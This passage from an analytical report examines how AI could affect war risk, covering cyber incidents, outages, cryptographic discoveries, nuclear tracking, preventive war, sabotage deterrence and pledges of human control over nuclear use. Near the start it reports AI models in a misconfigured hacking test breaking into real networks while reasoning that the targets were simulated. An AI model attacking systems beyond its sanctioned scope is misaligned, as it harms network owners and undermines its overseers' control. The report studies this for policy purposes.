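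Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking skills on fictional targets and had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, from a test in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

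The fourth intrusion took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after a search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. If a foreign government had asked in March whether an American company's model had broken into its network, the company could have wrongly denied it in good faith, and the US government would have had no better information.

The company also changed its mind about why the models had attacked real targets. In July it thought they had believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. The company had full records of what the models had written and done to help it reach this view, whereas investigators in another country would have had only the traces on their own network.

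Suppose one of these models had instead entered a Chinese military network. If Chinese investigators had recognised the model, they would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence, because they would have known that American forces used Claude in the war against Iran. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough to look like a determined operation. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, which would be odd for spies, but the investigators might have taken that for incompetence or a deliberate show of strength.

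In peacetime, China would probably have protested and searched its networks for other intruders. The same discovery would be much more dangerous during a blockade of Taiwan, on a network shared with nuclear forces. It would resemble Acton's case, in which a state blames its enemy for a third party's act, except that the third party would be a company in the enemy's own country. China would find it hard to believe that the intrusion was a test that went wrong.

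The excuse that an AI system acted by mistake would sound less weak now than it did before July 2026, because AI companies have put embarrassing accounts of their own systems' mistakes on the public record. Unfortunately, an intelligence agency caught using a commercial model could cite the same record to support a false claim of accident.

### The outages of November 2026

So many American computer systems failed in one week of November 2026 that people began to suspect a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Microsoft failure on 11 November that interrupted email around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November. The next day, Apple and the hotel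 company Marriott reported problems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network it uses for classified information.

Conspiracy theories about the outages spread on social media. The secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that someone in the technology industry had told him AI was to blame (Tangermann, 2026, *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*). But the administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the work of hostile actors. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused it.

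The NSA said its network had gone down during routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not restarted properly after staff patched a flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. AI had helped to find the flaw, so it may have contributed indirectly to the outage by prompting an urgent repair.

This was an easy test in most respects. The operators could examine their own equipment, the United States was not fighting a major power, and nobody needed to decide on retaliation before the engineers had finished their work. If China had been blockading Taiwan that week, officials would have found it much harder to dismiss the failure of a classified network as a bad patch. Acton's point about operators who blame a malfunction on sabotage would then have applied to several institutions at once.

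Dismissing every incident as a technical fault would also have been wrong. A week after the NSA outage, an anonymous source told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. The source said that the problem had been resolved, and it was not clear who was responsible. Officials in a crisis may also face both intrusions and ordinary breakdowns, and have to tell them apart before they respond.

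### How often states hold back

States have so far responded to cyber operations with restraint. Healey and Jervis (2020) set out the optimists' argument that no state has answered a cyberattack with conventional violence, and that there is at least as much evidence that cyber capabilities calm crises as that they worsen them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also found that cyber operations had not led to escalation, but warned that a more aggressive American policy could change that.

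Stuxnet, for example, was malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel. It destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators false readings that looked normal. Iran did not respond with a military attack. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump cancelled air strikes and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. Iran did not respond to that with force either.

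Israel came closer to an exception in May 2019, when it bombed a building in Gaza and said that Hamas hackers worked there. But Hamas is not a state, and the two sides were already exchanging fire.

Uncertainty about who caused an incident, or whether it was deliberate, can make restraint easier. A president who doesn't want a war can say that the culprit is unknown or that a drone may have strayed off course, and his rival can retreat without admitting anything. Perfect attribution would remove that option. Uncertainty is less helpful when leaders already expect an attack, because they may assume the worst.

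The absence of violent responses to past cyber intrusions is also limited evidence that the risk is low. If states had absorbed 100 serious intrusions without using force, the chance of a violent response to each one could still be as high as 3 per cent, because a risk of that size would produce no violence in 100 cases about 1 time in 20. If AI agents made such intrusions ten times as common, even a much smaller risk would matter. Healey and Jervis add that states are getting closer to causing death and major destruction with cyberattacks in peacetime.

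Acton worries most about a nuclear-armed state finding an intruder in its nuclear command system during a war with another such state. There is no known case of this. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Stuxnet struck, and the teenagers' intrusion into American networks in 1998 did not lead anyone to fear a nuclear attack.

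## Hidden strength, exposed arsenals and the fear of falling behind

Besides working out what a rival has just done, a government has to estimate how strong the rival is now and will be in a few years. Some analysts fear that states will misjudge each other's AI strength because they cannot see it. Some also fear that AI will expose the submarines and mobile missiles that states rely on to retaliate, or that a state that expects to fall behind for good will attack while it still can. These claims rest on different evidence, so it is reasonable to accept one and reject the others.

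### Why AI strength is hard to measure

During the Cold War, American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, and analysts could count them. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't reveal what the models inside can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could even show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes. Foreign governments can test commercial models, but not a company's unreleased models or an army's classified ones.

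A state could try to prove its strength by demonstrating it. This works for missiles, which are just as useful after a parade, but if a state reveals that it can read a rival's messages, the rival will change its codes.

Suppose such an ability raises country A's chance of winning a war from 50 to 75 per cent. The prize is again worth 100 and war costs each side 10, so A values war at 65. Country B doesn't know about the ability, still thinks the odds are even, and will concede at most 60. No deal is acceptable to both, even though A is right about its chances, unlike in the earlier example of false optimism. If A proves what it can do, B will change its codes and the odds will return to even. A therefore has good reason to keep quiet, and B may not find out until the war has started.

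Secrecy can also make leaders more cautious. In his chapter of the same volume, Fearon points out that AI-assisted hacking should make armed forces less sure that their own systems will work, because they can't know whether an enemy has got inside them. This doubt could slightly reduce the risk of war if both sides have it, but if only one side can find and remove intruders, that side could become more willing to attack.

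### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep online communications secure. The companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, and they declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

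*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government had been in private talks with AI companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reportedly said they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration reportedly asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

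An official in Beijing reading these statements would learn that the United States had held a secret advantage for months, but not how large it was, which systems it affected or whether American spies had used it. He might reasonably do nothing, or he might assume that the NSA had been reading Chinese military messages since the summer. New codes would not fully reassure him, because a spy can store encrypted messages and read them later. The NSA says America's adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

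Even Americans with no reason to fear the NSA read too much into its first public warning, on 2 December. The government had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but Elon Musk declared older protocols no longer secure and the price of bitcoin fell (Segal, 2026, *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the problem was.

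The warning should have reassured Beijing in one respect. The United States gave up part of its advantage by urging operators to replace the affected systems, whereas a government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would have told nobody. But the warning came after several months, and the NSA addressed it to the operators of sensitive American networks, so a suspicious Chinese official could conclude that Washington had protected itself first.

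China may have secret discoveries of its own. Chinese AI models helped researchers find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed new Chinese encryption standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The flaws were in experimental systems that nobody yet relies on, and the researchers published their findings. The episode shows that Chinese models can do useful work in this field, but Washington can't learn from it what Chinese laboratories have found and not published.

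Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. The cryptographic discoveries support her concern, because uncertainty about AI's abilities caused alarm before anyone was known to have used them. But the discoveries also count against her remedy, because fast progress gave the companies methods they could not publish without helping attackers. Brundage objects to the remedy on other grounds, arguing that racing encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

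### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear-armed states put missiles on submarines and trucks so that an enemy will not know where to aim. AI might help the enemy find them. Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while software combined their data with other intelligence. At sea, sensors placed in advance could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

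Finding a mobile launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can move before a weapon arrives. Suppose a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 4 kilometres, the attacker needs well over 50 warheads to cover the area. If only six minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, a handful would be enough. A launcher confined to a few roads would be easier to hit in both cases. AI could therefore help most by tracking the launcher and sending its new position to the weapon.

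Submarines are harder to track. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will make them easy to find soon, because the drones have to be small and quiet, have little power and cannot easily communicate through seawater. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a very large number of sensors. It would also require better batteries and smaller electronics, as well as better AI.

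A disarming attack also has to destroy every launcher at once. The table assumes that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one and that the outcomes are independent of each other.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A state with ten launchers has much more to fear from better tracking than a state with 100. But the attacker can't be sure which row applies. Fearon argues in his 2025 chapter that even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. A single mistake, such as taking a whole class of decoys for real launchers, could also make many of the attacks fail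 at once.

The defender can make an attack harder by building decoys. If it builds nine convincing ones for each launcher, the attacker needs ten times as many weapons. Fearon also suggests hiding spare weapons, keeping bombers in the air, disconnecting command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and choosing movements at random so that no AI system could predict them. He passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes if the oceans became too dangerous. AI can also help the side that is hiding. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape.

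AI-assisted missile defence faces similar countermeasures. A state could send more decoys, use missiles that change course or smuggle a bomb into the enemy's country. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

Some of these measures would create new dangers. A missile that needs no further contact after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can recall it. Countermeasures also take time to build, and a state might feel exposed for several years until they were ready.

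### When belief is enough

A government can't be certain that a rival has not found its submarines, so it has to act on what it believes. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a report warning that a tracking system could destabilise a nuclear balance just by appearing capable. The report also suggested that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. A state that fears its rival is about to perfect such a system may think it still has time to act.

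Schelling's example of surprise attack shows how much a belief can matter. In that example, striking first becomes the better choice once the chance of a mistaken attack by the other side passes 50 per cent. If a government comes to believe that a surprise attack would destroy its whole arsenal, it might value being surprised at −2 instead of −0.5, on a scale where peace is worth 1. The threshold would then fall to 20 per cent, even if its rival's weapons had not improved.

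The rival would find it hard to correct the mistake, because a denial would prove nothing and letting the other side inspect its tracking software would teach them how to hide from it.

Fearon accepts that beliefs matter but doubts that this one would lead to a planned nuclear attack. A leader would have to trust an untested system with the survival of his cities, and few gains would justify that risk. Fearon thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely danger, and that the remedy is to make retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Horowitz likewise thinks that tracking could undermine confidence in second-strike forces, but is unsure whether the tracking would work.

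Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries more about conventional attacks. He warns that autonomous weapons with AI-assisted targeting could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, though Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

The sceptics have the stronger case that AI will not soon make a disarming strike reliable against the United States, Russia or a well-prepared China. Their arguments are less reassuring for a smaller nuclear power, or for a government already convinced that its forces are vulnerable.

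### Attacking before power shifts

A pre-emptive attack is one a state launches because it believes its rival is about to attack. A preventive attack is meant to forestall a future loss of power, and a state might launch one even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that rearmament and new railways would make Russia too strong to fight by about 1917.

Fearon explained in 1995 why two countries might fail to negotiate their way out of such a situation. The rising country would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger it will have an incentive to demand a better deal. The declining country knows this, so it may attack now to avoid having to accept worse terms later.

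Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of five periods, and a war settles who gets it for all remaining periods. Each side loses 10 by fighting. A declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 30 per cent chance after the first period.

If the state fights now, it can expect half of 500, minus 10 for the cost of war, for a total of 240. If it waits, the most its rival can concede in the first period is the whole prize, worth 100. War in the second period would be worth 30 per cent of 400, minus 10, or 110, and the rival, now stronger, would only have to offer that much. Peace is therefore worth at most 210, so the state does better by attacking now.

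| | Later odds really 30% | Later odds really 45% |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 240 | 240 |
| Peace, first period | 100 | 100 |
| Peace, remaining four periods | 110 | 170 |
| Peace, total | 210 | 270 |

If the state is right about its decline, its attack is a deliberate war based on a correct forecast. But if its later odds are really 45 per cent, it has miscalculated, giving up a peace worth 270 for a war worth 240.

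War and peace are equally good choices when the later odds are 37.5 per cent. A government that thought 30 and 45 per cent equally likely would therefore value both at 240. A slightly more pessimistic intelligence report could then lead it to choose war, even though nobody has a good record of forecasting what AI will do for an army in five years.

The speed of a shift in power matters more than its size. If the odds fell from 50 to 30 per cent in steps of five points, the state would do better to wait than to attack in every period. In the first period, for example, war would be worth 240 and peace up to 270. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a similar argument about AI. A state that is behind has little reason to attack if the gains from AI are gradual, but it may want to strike before it is too late if they are abrupt and decisive.

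Raising the cost of war does only a little to discourage an attack, because it also lowers the value of peace by letting the rival offer less later. If war cost 50 instead of 10, attacking now would yield 200, while the best peace would yield only 170. Peace becomes the better choice only when war costs more than 150. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, which is a strong reason to expect restraint between nuclear-armed states.

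Nuclear weapons may also keep the odds from falling so far. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker on the battlefield. A country that fell behind in AI could therefore keep its independence, though it might lose influence or marginal territory.

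### Chip controls and distillation

American policy gives Chinese leaders reason to expect China to lose power. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

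That would be a serious setback for one company, but much less serious than a lasting fall in China's chances in a war, since a country can be a year behind in language models and still have plenty of missiles. But Chinese leaders don't know how far the controls will go. If they thought that AI would decide future wars and that the United States meant to keep them permanently behind, they might see their position as the 30 per cent case. Taiwan adds to the problem because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The fewer of these chips China can buy, the less it would lose if a war destroyed the factories.

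Washington has the opposite fear, that its lead will not last. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November, Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

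Distillation may make a preventive attack by China less likely, because a country that can copy its rival's progress cheaply has less reason to fear falling behind permanently. But it also makes American officials more anxious, and they respond by tightening controls, which makes Chinese officials more anxious. Each government can describe its own actions as defensive or routine, and neither can easily convince the other. So far they have fought over AI with licences, accusations and trade restrictions, which do much less damage than war and are easier to reverse.

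### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers think the fear of a rival's AI could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, no state would seek dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

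The argument needs four premises:

1. Superintelligence could give the first state to build it lasting dominance over the others.
2. Rivals would rather attack the project than accept this.
3. They could recognise a dangerous project in time.
4. They could stop it without starting a larger war.

Fearon's chapter challenges the idea of lasting dominance. If a country that loses the AI race can still destroy its rival's cities, he sees no good case for panic, an all-out race or a pre-emptive attack. His argument doesn't rule out every kind of dominance, since a state could become much richer or more influential without being able to invade a nuclear power.

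Even if Fearon is right about the facts, governments may not agree with him. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in his own chapter that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also depends on states' fear of falling behind. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that the right measures could make the resulting threats of sabotage more stable.

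The nuclear record only partly supports this. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Stuxnet later damaged Iran's enrichment plant, but neither target belonged to a nuclear-armed state. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The hardest part of MAIM may be recognising a dangerous project in time. A state has to act on a forecast of what a rival's software will be able to do, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects could bring lasting dominance, and intelligence agencies judge each project correctly nine times out of ten. Out of 200 projects, they would correctly identify 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly label 19 of the other 190 as dangerous. If states sabotaged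 all 28, about two thirds of their targets would be projects that could not have brought lasting dominance.

The cryptographic discoveries suggest that expecting such accuracy is optimistic. At least two companies found the weaknesses and kept them from the public for months. Foreign spies may have known, but satellite images of the data centres would have shown nothing unusual. A breakthrough that needed an enormous new data centre would be easier to spot.

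Sabotage might also escalate. In the example of shifting power, using sabotage to keep the odds at 50 per cent would raise the declining state's expected payoff over the last four periods from 110 to 190, a gain of 80. But a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in which the state lost 1,000 would mean an expected loss of 100, which is more than the gain.

Mueller discusses three ways a state can discourage attacks on its AI projects. It can harden or conceal its facilities so that an attack is less likely to succeed. It can also threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for instance by being more open or sharing technology. Concealment makes reassurance harder, and a threat to retaliate does little to deter a saboteur the victim may never identify.

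Brundage would allow threats of force in extreme cases, but only against a state that had broken clearly defined safety and security standards. That would reduce the guesswork, but rivals would first have to agree on the standards, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence that they believe already exists.

### RAND's six pathways

A study by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak brings many of these fears together. Its title is *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, and RAND summarises the six as follows:

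- AI gives a state such large advantages that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders attack to prevent a rival from gaining large advantages over them.
- AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to direct the public's anger abroad.
- An AI system starts or escalates a crisis by accident or because people lose control of it.
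- AI tools give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice.

A state may see an opportunity for aggression that doesn't exist. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns of overconfidence in a new technological edge and uses Germany's Schlieffen Plan as an example. Germany expected the plan to bring a quick victory over France in 1914, but the war lasted four years.

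Reducing the losses from war could also make overconfidence more dangerous. If machines did most of the fighting and each side's losses from war were only 4 points instead of 10, an overestimate of more than 8 points, rather than 20, would be enough to rule out a deal in Fearon's bargaining example. This applies mainly to limited conventional wars, because fighting with robots would not reduce the harm of losing a city.

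Burdette and his colleagues conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. This judgement is based on how states have behaved in the past, and it is a good starting point, since great powers have gone through many technological changes and shifts in power since 1945 without fighting a nuclear war.

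The verdict does not rule out AI making a crisis over Taiwan harder to end, even if AI does not start a war by itself. Some of the protections also depend on what leaders believe. Nuclear deterrence, for example, will do less to calm a government that thinks a rival has found its submarines, even if the rival has found none.

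## Human control over decisions to use force

Burdette and his colleagues count human oversight among the protections against a war caused by AI. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep it, at least for nuclear weapons. How much protection these promises offer depends on what human control means and which decisions it covers.

### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

A human is in the loop when a machine cannot act until a person approves. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which an operator must select and authorise specific targets. A human is on the loop when a machine picks and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.

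The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, but governments have never agreed on a definition. Most versions require that a person understands what the weapon will do, has enough time and information to judge whether it should, and bears responsibility for the result.

A weapon can satisfy one of these standards and fail another.

| Weapon | In the loop? | On the loop? | Meaningful control? |
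|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that shows its operator a blurred image and gives him two seconds to approve | Yes | Not needed | Probably not |
| A naval gun that shoots down missiles unless an officer stops it | No | Yes | Yes, if the officer knows its faults and chose when to switch it on |
| A missile that searches a desert for tanks and that nobody can recall | No | No | Arguably, if the commander knows that only enemy tanks are there |

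A government that promises to keep a human in the loop therefore rules out the gun but allows the drone, even though the drone's operator knows less about what he is shooting at. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but requires none of the three. It leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

### What governments have promised

Promises of human control over nuclear weapons are recent. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that states affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, proposed a similar commitment for American policy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that Pentagon staff thought the idea "weird". He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy,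 partly because the staff had more pressing disagreements.

| Who and when | Key words | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Nuclear use and some of the work that informs it |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | The same |
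| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| Xi, September 2026 | "maintain human control over AI technologies" | AI in general |
| Bessent on Trump and Xi, November 2026 | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major military actions, undefined |

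The most important difference is the word "informing" in the two 2022 statements. A president's decision depends on warnings and intelligence, so the word, read broadly, requires people to stay involved in producing those too. But neither statement lists which actions count as critical. The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026, including the word "informing".

Biden and Xi left it out of their statement. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that getting China to make the statement took a couple of years. He would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. The Chinese wording given in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) matches the English.

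China had little to gain by agreeing. Four months before the two leaders met, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) pointed out that the United States had already publicly made the commitment. Washington was in effect asking Beijing to match it without offering anything new in return.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control goes further in one way, by calling for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", not only nuclear ones. But Xi was less specific when he visited Washington in September 2026. In the Chinese account of the talks, Li and Yan's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he calls for human control of AI technology and does not mention nuclear weapons. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), matches it. China's list of eight outcomes from the visit, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026),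 includes an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no pledge about the use of force. These documents do not withdraw the 2024 statement, though Trump and Xi do not seem to have renewed it.

Translation adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese word for control in the September text, *guankong*, can also mean management or supervision, and a human on the loop might satisfy that meaning. According to the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University had to write parallel lists of definitions to understand each other.

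Russia says it considers human control of AI-equipped weapons an important constraint. But in December 2024 it told the United Nations that it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. This objection to these phrases is fair, but it also suits a government that wants to decide for itself how much control is enough. Russia's promise that human judgement will play a "decisive role" could even be compatible with Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, if a person had to switch the system on beforehand.

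In February 2026 India promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have made no such statement. Horowitz thinks North Korea is one of the states that might be tempted to automate.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

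The Chinese account of the meeting, Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reports no such agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. He does not mention military decisions, and the sentence is listed with his own remarks rather than with the points both sides agreed on.

Bessent may still be right. Governments often leave things out of their accounts of meetings, and Xi's public remarks are consistent with what Bessent says Xi agreed to in private. But both countries' accounts of the 2024 pledge used matching words, while the new pledge depends on a television interview with Bessent, the treasury secretary. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work.

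Bessent described the agreement in three ways in one interview. He first said it covered "any" military decision, then major military actions, and finally the launch of any "major military operation". An autonomous vessel that torpedoed a single crewed submarine would break the first version. It would break the second only if sinking a submarine counts as a major action, and it might not break the third if a person had ordered the patrol.

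In RAND's wargame, the sinking of one crewed submarine changed the whole conflict. An American admiral might see a similar attack as a minor tactical decision while China might see it as the start of a war, so both governments could believe they were keeping the agreement. "Involved" is also a weaker requirement than "in the loop", because a general who starts a campaign by switching on 1,000 autonomous drones has been involved even if no human approves the individual strikes.

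Trump and Xi could still put something more precise in writing. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### American law and a UN vote

The American promises in the table are presidential policy, which the next president can change. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to forbid federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Congress instead passed a milder provision, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

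A president could not repeal that sentence without Congress. But it states a policy and does not ban anything. Its words about human action apply only to carrying out the president's decision, not to the warnings and advice that lead to it, so the law is narrower than the Nuclear Posture Review.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 100 states in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both say that people will keep control of their own nuclear weapons. They evidently prefer to word that commitment themselves. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a yes vote would have had little consequence for them.

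### An officer approves a launch on a false warning

Suppose warning software falsely reports an attack, the officers on duty believe it, and their leaders order a nuclear launch. People have made every decision, so the government has kept the promise Biden and Xi made. It has probably also kept the American promise of 2022, since officers took part in informing the president.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes analysing such cases with event trees, a method borrowed from the nuclear power industry. The analyst starts with a fault and estimates the chance that each safeguard fails to catch it.

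Suppose the software produces a convincing false warning once in ten years, backup systems catch 99 per cent of these warnings, officers catch 99 per cent of the rest, and leaders refuse to launch on 99 per cent of any that still get through. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10 million a year. If automation bias leads the officers to catch only half of the warnings they see, the chance rises to 1 in 200,000. If the leaders also approve whatever the officers pass on, it rises to 1 in 2,000, even though humans are still in the loop.

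Petrov was useful in 1983 because he had reasons to doubt the warning system and could report his doubts. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion and has a minute to confirm it is much less useful. A standard of meaningful control would at least include whether the officer could examine the original data.

A recent case at sea had a better outcome. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer checked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster, retold the story as a warning about American military AI.

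It is also a good example of human control working. The officer caught the mistake by asking where the report had come from, but a commander who approved the boarding without asking would also have counted as a human in the loop.

### A president chooses from a ranked list

Vaddi thinks AI could help a president during a nuclear war by recommending options. It might identify targets that do not matter to the president's aims or that other weapons have already destroyed, which people would struggle to track.

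Suppose a model ranks eight possible responses to a warning of attack, and an aide shows the president only the top three. The fourth was to wait for another radar to confirm it. The president is free to choose, but he may never learn that waiting was an option. Every pledge in the table permits this arrangement.

Presidents have always depended on other people to narrow their choices, and a general can also leave out the best option. But the president can ask the general what he left out and why. He could ask a model too, though its explanation might not be the real reason for its ranking. It would be safer for the aide to show the president all eight options in no particular order, if there is time to read them.

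The president may also control less of an attack than he thinks. In a scenario Vaddi described to ChinaTalk, the president approves "option 1A", an attack on China's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region then find and strike the launchers without his approval for each one. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now, and Vaddi was describing what might be possible in 30 years.

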